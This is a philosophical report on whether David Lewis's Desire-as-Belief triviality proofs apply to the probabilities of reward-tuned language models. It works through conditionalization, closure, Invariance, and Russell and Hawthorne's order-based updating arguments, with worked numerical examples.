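# Does in-context updating in language models count as conditionalization for triviality arguments?

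## Credence, desirability and the question about language models

In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis proved a theorem in decision theory: if beliefs change in the way that Bayesian theory prescribes, degrees of desire cannot match degrees of belief about what is good, except in trivial cases. The theorem seems to rule out a natural way of reading a language model's probabilities. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot whether to tell their sister about a lost job, and the underlying model gives the answer "Yes" a probability of 0.9. Because the model was trained on people's ratings of its answers, which made highly rated answers more probable, it is natural to read the 0.9 as confidence that telling the sister would be good. The 0.9 would then seem to be both a degree of desire, since training has shaped it to fit what people want, and a degree of belief about what is good.

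Whether Lewis's theorem applies to a language model depends on whether the model meets the theorem's condition on how beliefs change. A model's probabilities shift whenever a user adds a sentence to the conversation, and researchers have found mixed evidence on whether these shifts follow Bayes' rule. Lewis wrote about people, or idealized versions of them. No published work seems to apply his theorem to models trained on ratings, so the case for applying it here depends on the arguments in this report.

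### Credence, desirability and Desire-as-Belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). P(A) stands for the credence in A. Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for changing credences: after learning exactly E, the new credence in A is the old P(A and E) divided by the old P(E). For example:

Before looking outside, a person has credence 0.4 that it is cloudy and 0.3 that it is cloudy and will rain. The person then learns only that it is cloudy, and their credence in rain becomes 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

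The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps. The person sets their credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. This preserves the ratios between the remaining credences, so after looking, our person still thinks "cloudy and rain" is three times as likely as "cloudy and dry". The rule says "exactly" because E has to be everything the person has just learned.

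Desirability comes from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. V(A), the desirability of A, is how good one expects things to be given that A is true. To compute it, one divides the ways A might be true into separate cases and averages their values, weighting each case by its credence given A. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, illustrate the idea with two boxes. Box A holds $100 if a tossed coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. Box B holds $80. If the coin landed heads, Box A is the better box to own. But a person who does not know how it landed should expect $50 from Box A and $80 from Box B, and so should be happier to hear that Box B is theirs. V(A) is therefore usually described as the news value of A, or how much the agent would welcome learning that A is true. Leonard Savage suggested this description to Jeffrey, and *Desire, Expectation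 and Invariance* (2015) repeats it.

For any proposition A, let good-A be the proposition that it would be good if A were true. (Lewis wrote this as A with a ring, or "halo", on top.) Desire-as-Belief is the thesis that V(A) equals P(good-A) for every proposition A, so a rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Since credences run from 0 to 1, the thesis makes sense only if desirabilities do too. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that desirabilities can be rescaled to fit as long as they have an upper and a lower limit. If $0 counts as 0 and $100 as 1, Box B has desirability 0.8, and the thesis requires a credence of 0.8 that getting Box B would be good.

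That requirement is odd even apart from any theorem. Russell and Hawthorne object that it conflates how likely a thing is to be good with how good it might be. Suppose a mystery box almost certainly contains socks, which are barely good, but has a small chance of containing a deadly python. The box is probably good to receive, yet very undesirable. One can repair the thesis by letting goodness come in degrees and matching desire to the expected degree. But Lewis's result extends to such versions, so *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) treats the simple version as a harmless simplification.

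Two features of good-A will matter for language models. First, the thesis leaves open what goodness consists in. Good-A could mean that A is objectively good, that A is right, or only that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. Second, as Hájek and Pettit stress, the thesis pairs each A with a single proposition good-A, the same one for every agent and every state of belief, and Lewis's results no longer apply if the pairing may vary with the agent's state of mind.

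### Why Lewis raised the issue, and what "trivial" means

On the view of motivation that philosophers trace to David Hume, belief and desire are different kinds of attitude. As Bradley and List (2008) put it in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, a belief belongs to an agent's representation of the world, while a desire is a preference that something be true, and it is the desire that moves the agent to act. In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), Lewis defends this view against an imagined opponent who offers a counterexample. A philosophy department must hire either Neiss, an affable old friend, or the disagreeable Meane, who is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. The opponent says that a belief about the good has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that the wish to hire the best candidate is also a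 desire, though a cold one, without the enthusiasm that goes with wanting a friend for a colleague.

The opponent could respond to this reply by granting that a cold desire was at work and adding that this desire is the belief that hiring Meane would be good, or at least that the two necessarily go together. Desire-as-Belief is Lewis's attempt to make that suggestion precise enough to refute. He returned to it in *Desire as belief II* (1996) with a simpler proof. There he states the idealization behind both papers, which is that people act to serve their values according to their credences, and that both values and credences attach to propositions.

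It is debatable how much of Hume's picture was at stake. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* argues that the thesis concerns rationality, not the make-up of the mind, so a follower of Hume could accept that rational people desire what they believe to be good. This reading suits the present question better than Lewis's because we can ask whether one set of numbers can satisfy the rules for both desirability and credence in goodness at the same time without settling whether a language model has desires of any kind.

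Lewis argues that Desire-as-Belief can hold for rational agents only trivially. A triviality result shows that a thesis holds only for agents whose opinions are extreme or nearly empty. That is usually a serious enough problem for the thesis, even though it does not show that the thesis contradicts itself. According to Williams, a non-trivial case requires the agent to give some credence to each of the four combinations of A being true or false with A being good or not good. A person who does not know whether the sister will hear about the job, does not know whether that would be good, and rules out no combination of the two meets this requirement, as does nearly everyone about nearly everything. Russell and Hawthorne derive a strange consequence from Desire-as-Belief and standard updating. An agent who gives A and good-A any credence at all must be certain that if A is not good, then A is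 true. The person with the lost job would have to be certain that if telling the sister is not good, then she will be told.

In the proof, the agent learns a well-chosen proposition, after which desirability and credence differ. The theorem is therefore about change. Williams points out that it allows V(A) and P(good-A) to be equal at a given moment, but a single update can make them unequal. Requiring only approximate equality does not help, since Hájek and Pettit observe that the resulting gap can be large. This matters for any application to language models, where nobody would expect two measured probabilities to match exactly.

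*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects one of the proof's assumptions, Invariance, which says that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that the proof is unsound, because ideas to which Lewis was himself committed refute an assumption it needs. These objections apply to the theorem for any agent, whereas the doubt about language models is whether they update in the way the proof assumes.

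### What the probabilities of a language model are

A language model is a function from text to probabilities. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street 2024) describes how it works. The text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A neural network turns each token into a list of numbers and refines these lists, layer by layer, using the other tokens. It then scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, each an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. To write, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Asked who directed the film *Fight Club*, it may draw "David" and then, with "David" now part of the input, "Fincher".

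The context is the text the model has before it at a given step, including what it has written so far. The string probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. It measures how probable the sequence is as text, and is not a credence in what the sequence states. A fifty-word sentence whose words each have a probability of 0.8 has a string probability of roughly one in seventy thousand, but it may still be true and be the model's best answer. Keeling and Street describe several methods for getting at something more like belief. Researchers can have the model state a percentage, pose the same question many times and count the answers, or present a proposition with the words "True or False?" and look up the probability of "True". In this report, an elicited credence is a probability for a proposition that comes from the model's stated number or its answer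 tokens. The term does not imply that the model has credences. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have them, but find the evidence inconclusive and warn that present methods may fail to track credences even if they exist.

A model's probabilities depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and on the context. Initial training sets the weights by having the network predict the next token throughout a vast amount of text and adjusting them wherever it gave the true token too little probability. After that, the probabilities can change because the weights change or because the context does, and we have to distinguish these to answer the question about Lewis's theorem.

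One way is to change the context and leave the weights alone. A model shown some film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", will often label a new review correctly. This is in-context learning, which *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes as prediction from a set of observations in the prompt, without retraining or fine-tuning. In-context updating is used here more broadly to mean any change in the output probabilities that results from adding text to the context while the weights stay fixed. For example, if the user adds that the sister is in hospital, and the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, that is an in-context update. This is the nearest a deployed model comes to learning a proposition during a conversation, so it is the obvious candidate for the step at which Lewis's agent conditionalizes.

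The other way is to change the weights, as fine-tuning does. In fine-tuning by reward, the model writes answers, and each answer gets a score from people, from a second model that imitates their judgments, or from an automatic check. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. The tuned model's probability for an answer reflects both how likely the answer was as text under the reference model and how well such answers scored.

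In a tuned model, the probability of an answer determines how often the model gives it, which is roughly the role that strength of desire plays in a Humean account of action. Training has also raised or lowered that probability according to how good people found such answers. It is therefore easy to read the probability as a credence that the answer is good. Someone who does so is in effect claiming that Desire-as-Belief, the thesis Lewis's theorem threatens, is true of the model.

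The 0.9 on "Yes" need not be the model's credence that telling the sister would be good. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, study models that recommend one of three flights to a user whose preferences they must infer. An ideal Bayesian adviser would form beliefs about the preferences, use them to calculate the expected value of each flight, and only then arrive at probabilities for recommending each one. Because different beliefs can lead to the same recommendation probabilities, Tsvilodub and colleagues treat the probabilities of the answer tokens as the model's policy for choosing and estimate its beliefs separately, from the network's internal states. Their models learned from examples of recommendations, not from rewards, but the distinction between policy and belief still applies here.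 The 0.9 may reflect what the model is disposed to advise, while its elicited credence is some other number. Desire-as-Belief would then require the two numbers to agree, and to keep agreeing whatever the user adds to the context.

### Two findings and the question about each

Some tests make in-context updating look roughly Bayesian. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared how models' probabilities shifted after a piece of evidence with the shifts that Bayes' theorem prescribes, given the models' own probabilities for that evidence. The two were correlated, more strongly in larger models. None of the models had been fine-tuned. Xie and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that an ideal predictor trained on a certain kind of artificial data learns in context by implicit Bayesian inference. *What Bayesian Updating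 Presupposes* (2026) cautions that this argument relies on specific assumptions and does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

Other tests show incoherence. Falck and colleagues showed that models of the time could shift their predictions, on average, after generating extra data points for themselves, even though doing so taught them nothing new. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found both kinds of result in one set of experiments. The models departed badly from Bayes' rule when they had to answer at once, but several came close to it when they could first reason at length.

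If the proof applies to a language model, the 0.9 cannot be read as a credence about goodness. These findings do not obviously settle whether it applies. In-context updating that roughly agrees with Bayes' rule on ordinary evidence might not be enough, because the proof requires that the model conditionalize on particular propositions, some of them about what is good, and still be in a reasonable state afterwards. Incoherent updating might not rescue the credence reading either, because Russell and Hawthorne derive similar results from much weaker assumptions about updating than conditionalization. And if numbers that shift incoherently do not count as credences, that reading fails for a different reason.

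## How Lewis's proof uses conditionalization

Lewis's simpler proof, from 1996, conditionalizes on two particular pieces of evidence, the proposition A itself and the proposition "A or good-A". The narrower question for this proof is therefore whether a language model conditionalizes on those two propositions. A model could follow Bayes' rule closely on film reviews and weather reports, but the proof would not apply to it if it updated on those two propositions in some other way.

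### The 1996 proof, line by line

Let P and V be a rational agent's credences and desirabilities at the start. P′ and V′ are what they become if she learns A. Q gives her credences if, starting from the same point, she learns "A or good-A" instead. Bradley and Stefánsson restate the proof in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, and with every step written out it goes like this:

1. V(A) = P(good-A). This is Desire-as-Belief at the start.
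2. V′(A) = P′(good-A). This is Desire-as-Belief again, after she has learned A.
3. V′(A) = V(A). This is Invariance.
4. P′(good-A) = P(good-A), from the three lines above.
5. P′(good-A) = P(good-A given A). *Conditionalization on A.*
6. P(good-A given A) = P(good-A), from lines 4 and 5. In other words, A and good-A are probabilistically independent.
7. Q(good-A given A) = P(good-A given A). *Conditionalization on "A or good-A".* The update removes only the case in which A and good-A are both false, so among the cases where A is true, the share in which good-A is also true stays the same.
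8. Q(good-A) is greater than P(good-A). *Conditionalization on "A or good-A".* Every case in which good-A is true survives, and the update scales each of them up.
9. Q(good-A) is greater than Q(good-A given A), from lines 6, 7 and 8.
10. Q(good-A given A) = Q(good-A). Lines 1 to 6 apply to any reasonable state, including the one she is in after learning "A or good-A". *Conditionalization on A, starting from Q.*

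Lines 9 and 10 contradict each other. The agent must start with some credence in A, some in good-A, and some in both being false. Otherwise, "A or good-A" would rule nothing out or the ratios would be undefined.

In line 5, P(good-A given A) is a ratio between credences the agent has now, before she has learned anything. Only the update rule connects that ratio to her credence in good-A after she learns A. Her credences could be coherent at every moment and still not follow that rule.

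The smallest example has four equally likely cases.

| Case | At the start | After learning "A or good-A" | After then learning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, good-A true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A true, good-A false | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A false, good-A true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A false, good-A false | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Credence in good-A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

At the start, the agent's credence in good-A and her credence in good-A given A are both 1/2, as independence requires. After she learns "A or good-A", her credence in good-A is 2/3, but her credence in good-A given A is still 1/2. If she then learns A, her credence in good-A drops back to 1/2. Desire-as-Belief requires the desirability of A to drop too, which Invariance rules out.

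Let A be the proposition that the sister will hear about the lost job, and good-A the proposition that it would be good if she did. Suppose a friend who knows the family and what will happen says only that either she will hear or it would be good if she did. This rules out the case where A and good-A are both false. Credence in good-A depends on all the cases, so it rises when this one is ruled out. But the remark gives no reason to welcome the news that she will hear any more than before, because the desirability of A depends only on the cases where A is true.

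Other evidence also makes the two credences differ. Bradley and List use the proposition that A and good-A are not both true. In the example, learning it lowers the credence in good-A to 1/3 and the credence in good-A given A to zero. The conditional credence can also end up higher than the unconditional one. If the agent learns that good-A is true only if A is, her credence in good-A falls to 1/3 while her credence in good-A given A stays at 1/2.

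Suppose that things are worth 1 when A is true and good, and 0 when A is true and not good. V(A) and the credence in good-A *given A* are then both 1/2 in every column of the table. Campbell credits Huw Price with showing, in 1989, that Lewis's argument does not refute the conditional thesis, which says that these two quantities are always equal. Lewis did not dispute this. As Campbell reconstructs his reply, the conditional thesis amounts to saying that there is one objective good, the same for everybody, and that each rational agent desires A to the degree that she expects this good given A. Lewis thought that this was an anti-Humean view, but not the one he had set out to refute. For a tuned model, the proof therefore threatens a reading of the 0.9 as a credence that telling the sister would be good, but not a reading of it as the credence that telling her would be good supposing that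 it happens.

### Closure

Lines 2 and 10 rely on a premise that philosophers call closure, which is separate from the update rule. Under closure, if a credence function is reasonable, then so is the result of conditionalizing it on any proposition to which it gives positive credence. Russell and Hawthorne state the assumption for credences and desirabilities together, and describe it as substantive but very natural. Without closure, a defender of Desire-as-Belief could accept all the arithmetic and reply that an agent who ends up with 2/3 and 1/2 is no longer in a reasonable state. Desire-as-Belief concerns only reasonable states, so the arithmetic would not refute it.

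Lewis treats closure as part of the thesis he is attacking. In a passage of the 1996 paper that Hájek and Pettit quote, he writes that the thesis "is supposed to continue to hold under redistributions of credence", and he then redistributes by conditionalizing on A. Williams thinks this step is the natural one to resist. Lewis's proof requires that any proposition whatever could be the whole of what somebody learns, which is a stronger claim than that people should conditionalize on whatever they learn. Williams doubts, in particular, that someone can learn a purely factual proposition such as A without changing their opinions about whether each thing is good, all things considered.

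Lewis had already addressed this objection in a related debate about conditionals. In 1976 he proved a similar theorem against the idea that the probability of "if A, then C" is always the conditional probability of C given A. In the sequel, *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (1986), he concedes that he had given no good reason to assume closure under conditionalizing in general, and that he should have assumed it only for evidence propositions. These are the most specific descriptions of the total evidence that a person might have at a given time. They are mutually exclusive, and there are finitely many of them because people's powers of discrimination are limited. Lewis then proves the theorem again from this weaker assumption.

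The repair does not work for the 1996 proof as it stands. A and "A or good-A" overlap, so they cannot both be among the mutually exclusive things that one person might learn at one moment. Lewis could answer that different people, or one person on different days, might learn them, and that the thesis covers all of these people. That seems fair, but somebody's total evidence would still have to be exactly "A or good-A". The example of the friend's odd remark does not quite meet this condition, because the listener also learns that the friend said it, when, and in what tone. A person typing to a language model can at least add that exact sentence to the context, but whether the model then learns exactly what the sentence states is a separate question.

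Lewis also considers a more radical objection, that conditionalizing never leads from one reasonable state to another. Once a credence reaches zero, conditionalizing can't raise it. An agent who conditionalizes therefore permanently rules out the possibility that she mistook her evidence, and would bet against it at any odds. Lewis agrees that ordinary people should not do this, but he thinks an ideally rational agent should, because she never mistakes her evidence. If she gave a little credence to that possibility, someone could keep selling her insurance against mistakes she never makes.

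This is a special case of his general argument for the rule in *Why Conditionalize*. A bet on rain that is called off unless it is cloudy has the same outcome as a plan to wait and bet on rain only if it is cloudy. If an agent's price for the later bet will differ from her price for the first, she is offering two prices for the same thing, and a bookmaker can profit from the difference. The argument shows at most what an ideal agent would do. Byrne and Hájek accordingly list the claim that Lewis's result applies only to hyper-idealized agents as one way an anti-Humean might escape it.

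### The 1988 proof and its successor of 1995

Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating that doesn't require becoming certain of anything. Suppose the person in the weather example, whose credence in rain given cloud was 0.75, only glimpses the sky through a curtain, and their credence in cloud rises to 0.8 instead of 1. Jeffrey conditionalization keeps the credence in rain given cloud at 0.75. If rain never falls from a clear sky, the new credence in rain is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. In general, the new credence in X is the old P(X given E) times the new credence in E, plus the old P(X given not-E) times the new credence in not-E. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case where the new credence in E is 1.

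Lewis's 1988 proof uses this rule. The algebra is heavier, and Hájek and Pettit describe its main idea. Let e be the new credence in E. As e varies, the credence in good-A moves along a straight line:

e × P(good-A given E) + (1 − e) × P(good-A given not-E).

The desirability of A is an average over the ways A could be true, so one has to divide by the new credence in A, and that changes with e as well. If the values of the most specific possibilities stay fixed, the new desirability is

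[e × P(A given E) × V(A and E) + (1 − e) × P(A given not-E) × V(A and not-E)] / [e × P(A given E) + (1 − e) × P(A given not-E)].

A straight line and a quotient of this kind agree over a range of values of e only in special cases. In the four-case example, let E be "A or good-A", which has credence 3/4 at the start. The credence in good-A is then two-thirds of e, while V(A) stays at 1/2, so they agree only when e is 3/4 and the agent has learned nothing. If a half-heard remark moves e to 0.9, the credence in good-A rises to 0.6 and V(A) is still 1/2.

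So Desire-as-Belief can fail without the agent becoming certain of anything. This avoids the objection about permanently ruling out possibilities, which may be why Lewis chose the more complicated proof first. In 1986 he had done the same for conditionals, adding a version of the theorem for agents who raise their credence in the evidence without ever reaching 1. According to Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, the 1988 proof assumes only that Jeffrey conditionalizing is a rationally permissible way to change one's mind, not that reason requires it. By 1996 Lewis thought the proof was needlessly complicated.

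*Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, a short article by Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi (1995), appeared between Lewis's two papers. It concludes that an agent who satisfies the thesis must either be opinionated, having practically nothing left to be uncertain about, or be indifferent, finding everything equally desirable.

Nearly the same result follows from the steps of the 1996 proof. By line 6, A and good-A are independent. If the agent is uncertain about both, each of the four cases has some credence, and learning "A or good-A" produces the contradiction. So whenever she is uncertain about A, she must be certain that good-A is true or certain that it is false, and V(A) must be exactly 1 or 0. Suppose she gives some credence to each of three incompatible possibilities, and that one has desirability 1 and another 0. She is uncertain whether one of these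 two is true, because the third is still open, but the desirability of that proposition is an average of 1 and 0 that falls strictly between them. That is impossible, so all three possibilities must be equally desirable, and an agent can care which possibility is true only if she has at most two left.

### Keeping facts and values apart

The evidence that causes the problem, "A or good-A", combines a claim about what happens with a claim about what would be good. Bradley and List consider a model that separates the two. They treat each possible world as a pair, a complete factual state and a complete evaluative state, and require the credence in each pair to be the product of the credences in its two parts. Learning a purely factual proposition then never changes the credence in a purely evaluative one. If A is purely factual and good-A purely evaluative, Desire-as-Belief and Invariance both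 hold, however many facts the agent learns. The four-case example starts out in this form, since each 1/4 is 1/2 × 1/2, so learning A, or a weather report, leaves the credence in good-A at 1/2. This result does not cover learning "A or good-A", which is not purely factual.

This shows that the thesis has non-trivial instances if one limits what agents can learn. But Bradley and List's guarantee does not cover claims that are partly factual, which is a serious limitation. "It would be good if she heard" is such a claim, because whether it would be good for the sister to hear about the job depends on facts such as whether she is in hospital. Bradley and List recognize the problem, and the version of Desire-as-Belief that they find least objectionable applies only to complete factual states, which leave no further facts for goodness to depend on. People don't ask chatbots about complete factual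 states, so this version does not cover their questions.

Campbell keeps Invariance and objects to the four cases. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. H would trivially be good, so a rational agent gives good-H a credence of 1, and by Desire-as-Belief V(H) is 1. By the same reasoning, V(not-H) is 0. Jeffrey's averaging rule then makes the desirability of a tautology equal to P(H), and conditionalizing on A makes the desirability of A equal to P(H given A). Applying Desire-as-Belief again yields P(good-A) = P(H given A). Campbell concludes that the credence in good-A is really a conditional credence that already supposes A. Supposing A a second time changes nothing, so A and good-A stay independent whatever the agent learns. On this view, Lewis begged the question when he drew good-A as a region overlapping A and so divided credence among four separate areas.

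It is doubtful that this helps Desire-as-Belief. According to the thesis, good-A is a proposition, so an agent who learns "A or good-A" and conditionalizes must raise her credence in good-A unless she was already certain of one of the two. The same update does not change P(H given A). The equation that Campbell derives from the thesis therefore cannot hold after the update either, and he seems to have found a second contradiction rather than a way out of the first. Campbell anticipates a similar reply, that Lewis's theorem about conditionals seems to show that no proposition can have a credence that always matches a given conditional credence. He answers that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave about desire, and that the theorem is itself controversial. Both points are fair, but neither provides a proposition whose credence always matches P(H given A).

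### Invariance

Line 3 of the proof has drawn the most criticism. Williams derives it as follows. V(A) is an average weighted by credences given A. If the agent learns A and conditionalizes, these weights stay the same, because conditionalizing on A a second time has no effect. If the values of the individual possibilities also stay the same, so does the average. In Russell and Hawthorne's box example, a person who expects $50 if Box A is hers still expects $50 after hearing that it is. The proof therefore uses conditionalization at line 3 as well as at the lines marked for it.

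Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* that Invariance contradicts Jeffrey's decision theory, in which Lewis states his proof. Since a tautology is never news, Jeffrey gives every tautology the same constant desirability, by convention zero. The desirability of the tautology "A or not-A" is also the average of V(A) and V(not-A), weighted by the agent's credences in A and not-A. As the credence in A rises towards 1, V(A) gets almost all the weight, so it must move towards zero to keep the average there. When the agent becomes certain of A, V(A) is zero. Learning A therefore changes its desirability unless it was already zero.

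In the boxes case, suppose that each box is equally likely to be hers, so she expects $65. News that she has Box A is then $15 worse than what she expects, and news that she has Box B is $15 better. Once she knows that Box A is hers, being told so again gives her no news, so its desirability has gone from −15 to 0. Bradley and Stefánsson point to other cases that fit this pattern. Someone nearly certain to live through the day is not very excited to hear that they will. People pay to make something true, but not if they already know it is true. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates holds that we desire only what we do not yet have.

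Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, replies that the two sides are measuring desirability from different zero points. In the example, Box A is worth $50 both before and after on a scale of expected dollars, but it goes from −15 to 0 on a scale whose zero is always the agent's current position. Schwarz compares the dispute to one about whether temperature is really in Celsius or in Fahrenheit. Jeffrey had said much the same in 1977. Schwarz advises choosing one scale and keeping to it, in which case Invariance holds. This view gets some support from Stefánsson's own earlier article against Invariance, *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, according to which both Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce accept Invariance in their books, or at least a thesis that implies it.

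Bradley and Stefánsson come close to agreeing with the diagnosis. They say that when Invariance fails in Jeffrey's theory, this reflects how the theory assigns numbers, not a change in how worlds are ranked. But Desire-as-Belief equates desirabilities with credences, whose zero and one are fixed, and this seems to favour Lewis. If the desirability scale were reset after each piece of news, then, assuming tautologies were assigned the same desirability each time, a person who had just learned of a shipwreck and a person who had just learned of a rescue would have to give the same credence to the proposition that what they had learned was good. A defender of Desire-as-Belief therefore has good reason to prefer a fixed scale, and Invariance follows on that scale.

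This follows if the values of the most specific possibilities stay fixed, and Lewis gave a separate argument that they must. A fully specific possibility settles everything relevant, including what is good. Suppose that pain were the only good and that everyone were about to be in terrible and everlasting pain. Lewis says that he has to value this possibility highly, since pain is good in it. His actual opinion that pain is bad leads him to give the possibility almost no credence, but does not affect its value. So no change of opinion about what is good can change the value of a fully specific possibility.

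Bradley and Stefánsson object that this works only if each case settles the goodness of everything, including itself. Some proposition would then have to state, along with all the other facts, that its own truth would be good. Self-referential propositions have caused trouble elsewhere in philosophy, and a believer in Desire-as-Belief need not accept them. Bradley and List's framework has a proposition good-A for every factual A, but none saying that it would be good if A were good. The objection weakens Lewis's reason for holding the values of worlds fixed, but it does not show that those values vary. Anyone who holds them fixed for another reason still gets Invariance.

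Bradley and List also object that Invariance loses its appeal whenever A and good-A are correlated. They say that if A's truth is a sign that A is good, we should expect learning A to change how an agent values it. This seems to overlook that V(A) is already calculated on the supposition that A is true, so it reflects anything A's truth would reveal about goodness before the agent learns A. Bradley and List also give the example of athletes who are better at the high jump than at sprinting, and who hope that the standard of athletic merit favours jumpers. On learning that they will run the 100 metres well, these athletes might hope for the opposite. That is plausible, but here news about a race changes the desirability of a standard, whereas Invariance concerns only the desirability of a proposition after the agent learns that same proposition.

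Byrne and Hájek offer the anti-Humean another way out, which is to define desirability using causal decision theory. This theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, not by what it is merely a sign of. It weights each outcome by how likely it would be if A were made true, and these weights can differ from the credences conditional on A. Williams illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald had not shot him, Kennedy would probably have lived. With causal weights, learning A can change the value of A even when the values of the possibilities stay fixed, so line 3 fails.

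Williams argues that it does not help much. He replaces the credences one has after learning A with those one has on the supposition that A were true, because supposing the same thing twice has no further effect. It follows that, for an agent who knows all the objective chances, A and good-A must be independent in the chances themselves. Updating the chance function on "A or good-A" violates this independence, just as updating the credences did. The new proof does require that such an updated chance function be possible, which is another form of closure.

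A successful argument against Invariance would still not vindicate Desire-as-Belief, because Bradley and Stefánsson also refute the simple thesis with a counterexample that does not assume Invariance.

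## How much of conditionalization the proofs need

Conditionalization makes the evidence certain and preserves the ratios between credences in the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. The order in which the agent learns two propositions doesn't affect the final state, and learning a proposition a second time changes nothing. An update rule can have some of these features without the others. Knowing that an agent does not conditionalize therefore tells us little about whether a triviality proof applies to it unless we also know which features the proof uses. Some proofs against theses like Desire-as-Belief use very few.

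### Order and repetition

Russell and Hawthorne's framework doesn't use numerical credences. S is an agent's state of mind, and S[A] is the state that results from updating S on A. If no reasonable state results, S rules out A, and they call S[A] the absurd state, which no further update changes. An update rule is commutative if S[A][B] is always the same state as S[B][A], and idempotent if S[A][A] is always the same as S[A]. Conditionalization has both properties, but so does the much cruder rule of keeping a list of possibilities and crossing off those in which the evidence is false.

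They prefer to think of an update as adding a supposition rather than as learning. Nobody could learn both that it is raining and that they will never learn that it is, but anyone can suppose it. This avoids part of the worry about closure, namely that some propositions could never be the whole of what somebody learns. It also means that commutativity is about the order in which suppositions are added, and only indirectly about the order in which evidence arrives.

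Their main targets are weaker than Desire-as-Belief. One of them, Good News, is the principle that once an agent has learned good-A, A should be better news to her than a tautology such as 2 + 2 = 4, unless she has ruled A out. Good News does not put desires and credences on the same scale. The mystery box with the python is not a counterexample to it either, because learning that the box is good to receive rules out the python.

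Let v(S) be how good the agent in state S expects things to be. The desirability of A in that state is then v(S[A]), and Good News requires it to exceed v(S) whenever the agent has just learned good-A. The proof against it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that in some reasonable state S an agent could learn A and then good-A without ending up in the absurd state. Call the state she ends up in T, so T = S[A][good-A].
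2. She has just learned good-A, so Good News applies. It requires v(T[A]) to be greater than v(T), unless T rules out A.
3. T[A] = S[A][good-A][A], by the definition of T.
4. S[A][good-A][A] = S[A][A][good-A]. *Commutativity* lets good-A and the second A change places.
5. S[A][A][good-A] = S[A][good-A], which is T. *Idempotence* removes the repeated A.
6. So T[A] = T. Since T is not absurd, it does not rule out A, and v(T[A]) = v(T). This contradicts line 2.
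7. No reasonable state therefore lets an agent learn A and then good-A. By *commutativity* again, none lets her learn good-A and then A.

In other words, nothing good can be true. Someone who learned that it would be good if the sister heard about the lost job would have to conclude that she won't hear about it.

The same reasoning refutes two relatives of Good News. According to the first, learning that A is better than B should make A more desirable than B. This implies that A, B and "A is better than B" can never all be true. But winning a million dollars is better than having a pleasant lunch, and a person might do both. According to the second, learning that A has value x should make x the desirability of A. This implies that a person who knows that one box holds ten dollars and another holds twenty could not receive both boxes.

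The dispute about Invariance does not affect the proof, which assumes only that once an agent has accepted A, A is no better news to her than a tautology. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* defends this assumption, arguing that learning A changes A's desirability to that of the tautology.

Russell and Hawthorne, however, build closure into their definitions, so a state that cannot reasonably be updated on A counts as ruling A out, whatever the reason. Someone who rejects closure could accept line 7 but take it to mean only that no reasonable state results from learning both propositions. Even that is hard to believe for propositions as ordinary as "she will hear" and "it would be good if she heard".

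Desire-as-Belief itself takes a little more to refute. Suppose an agent learns "A or good-A" and then A. By commutativity, she ends up in the same state as if she had learned A first. But once she has learned A, "A or good-A" adds no information, so this is the same state as if she had learned only A. Learning "A or good-A" therefore doesn't change the desirability of A and so, by Desire-as-Belief, doesn't change her credence in good-A. Under conditionalization, good-A must then be independent of "A or good-A", which is possible only if she was already certain of the disjunction or gave good-A no credence.

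As Russell and Hawthorne note, this argument puts good-A inside a disjunction, and other forms of it use a conjunction or a negation. Some philosophers think that evaluative sentences lack truth conditions, and they might refuse to combine good-A with other propositions in these ways. Lewis once suggested a similar move for conditionals, along with a restriction on the rule for adding probabilities. Neither move would help Good News, because its proof doesn't combine good-A with anything else or add probabilities.

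### Evaluative claims as tests

Russell and Hawthorne think that commutativity is the only assumption worth giving up. To describe what giving it up might look like, they borrow a model from dynamic semantics, a theory on which the meaning of a sentence is a rule for changing the state of a conversation. The rule for "snow is white" is to discard the possibilities in which snow is not white, and rules of this kind commute. The rule for "it might be raining" is a test that leaves the state unchanged if rain is still possible and otherwise produces the absurd state. One can therefore hear "it might be raining" and then "it is not raining" without trouble, but hearing them in the opposite order leads to the absurd state.

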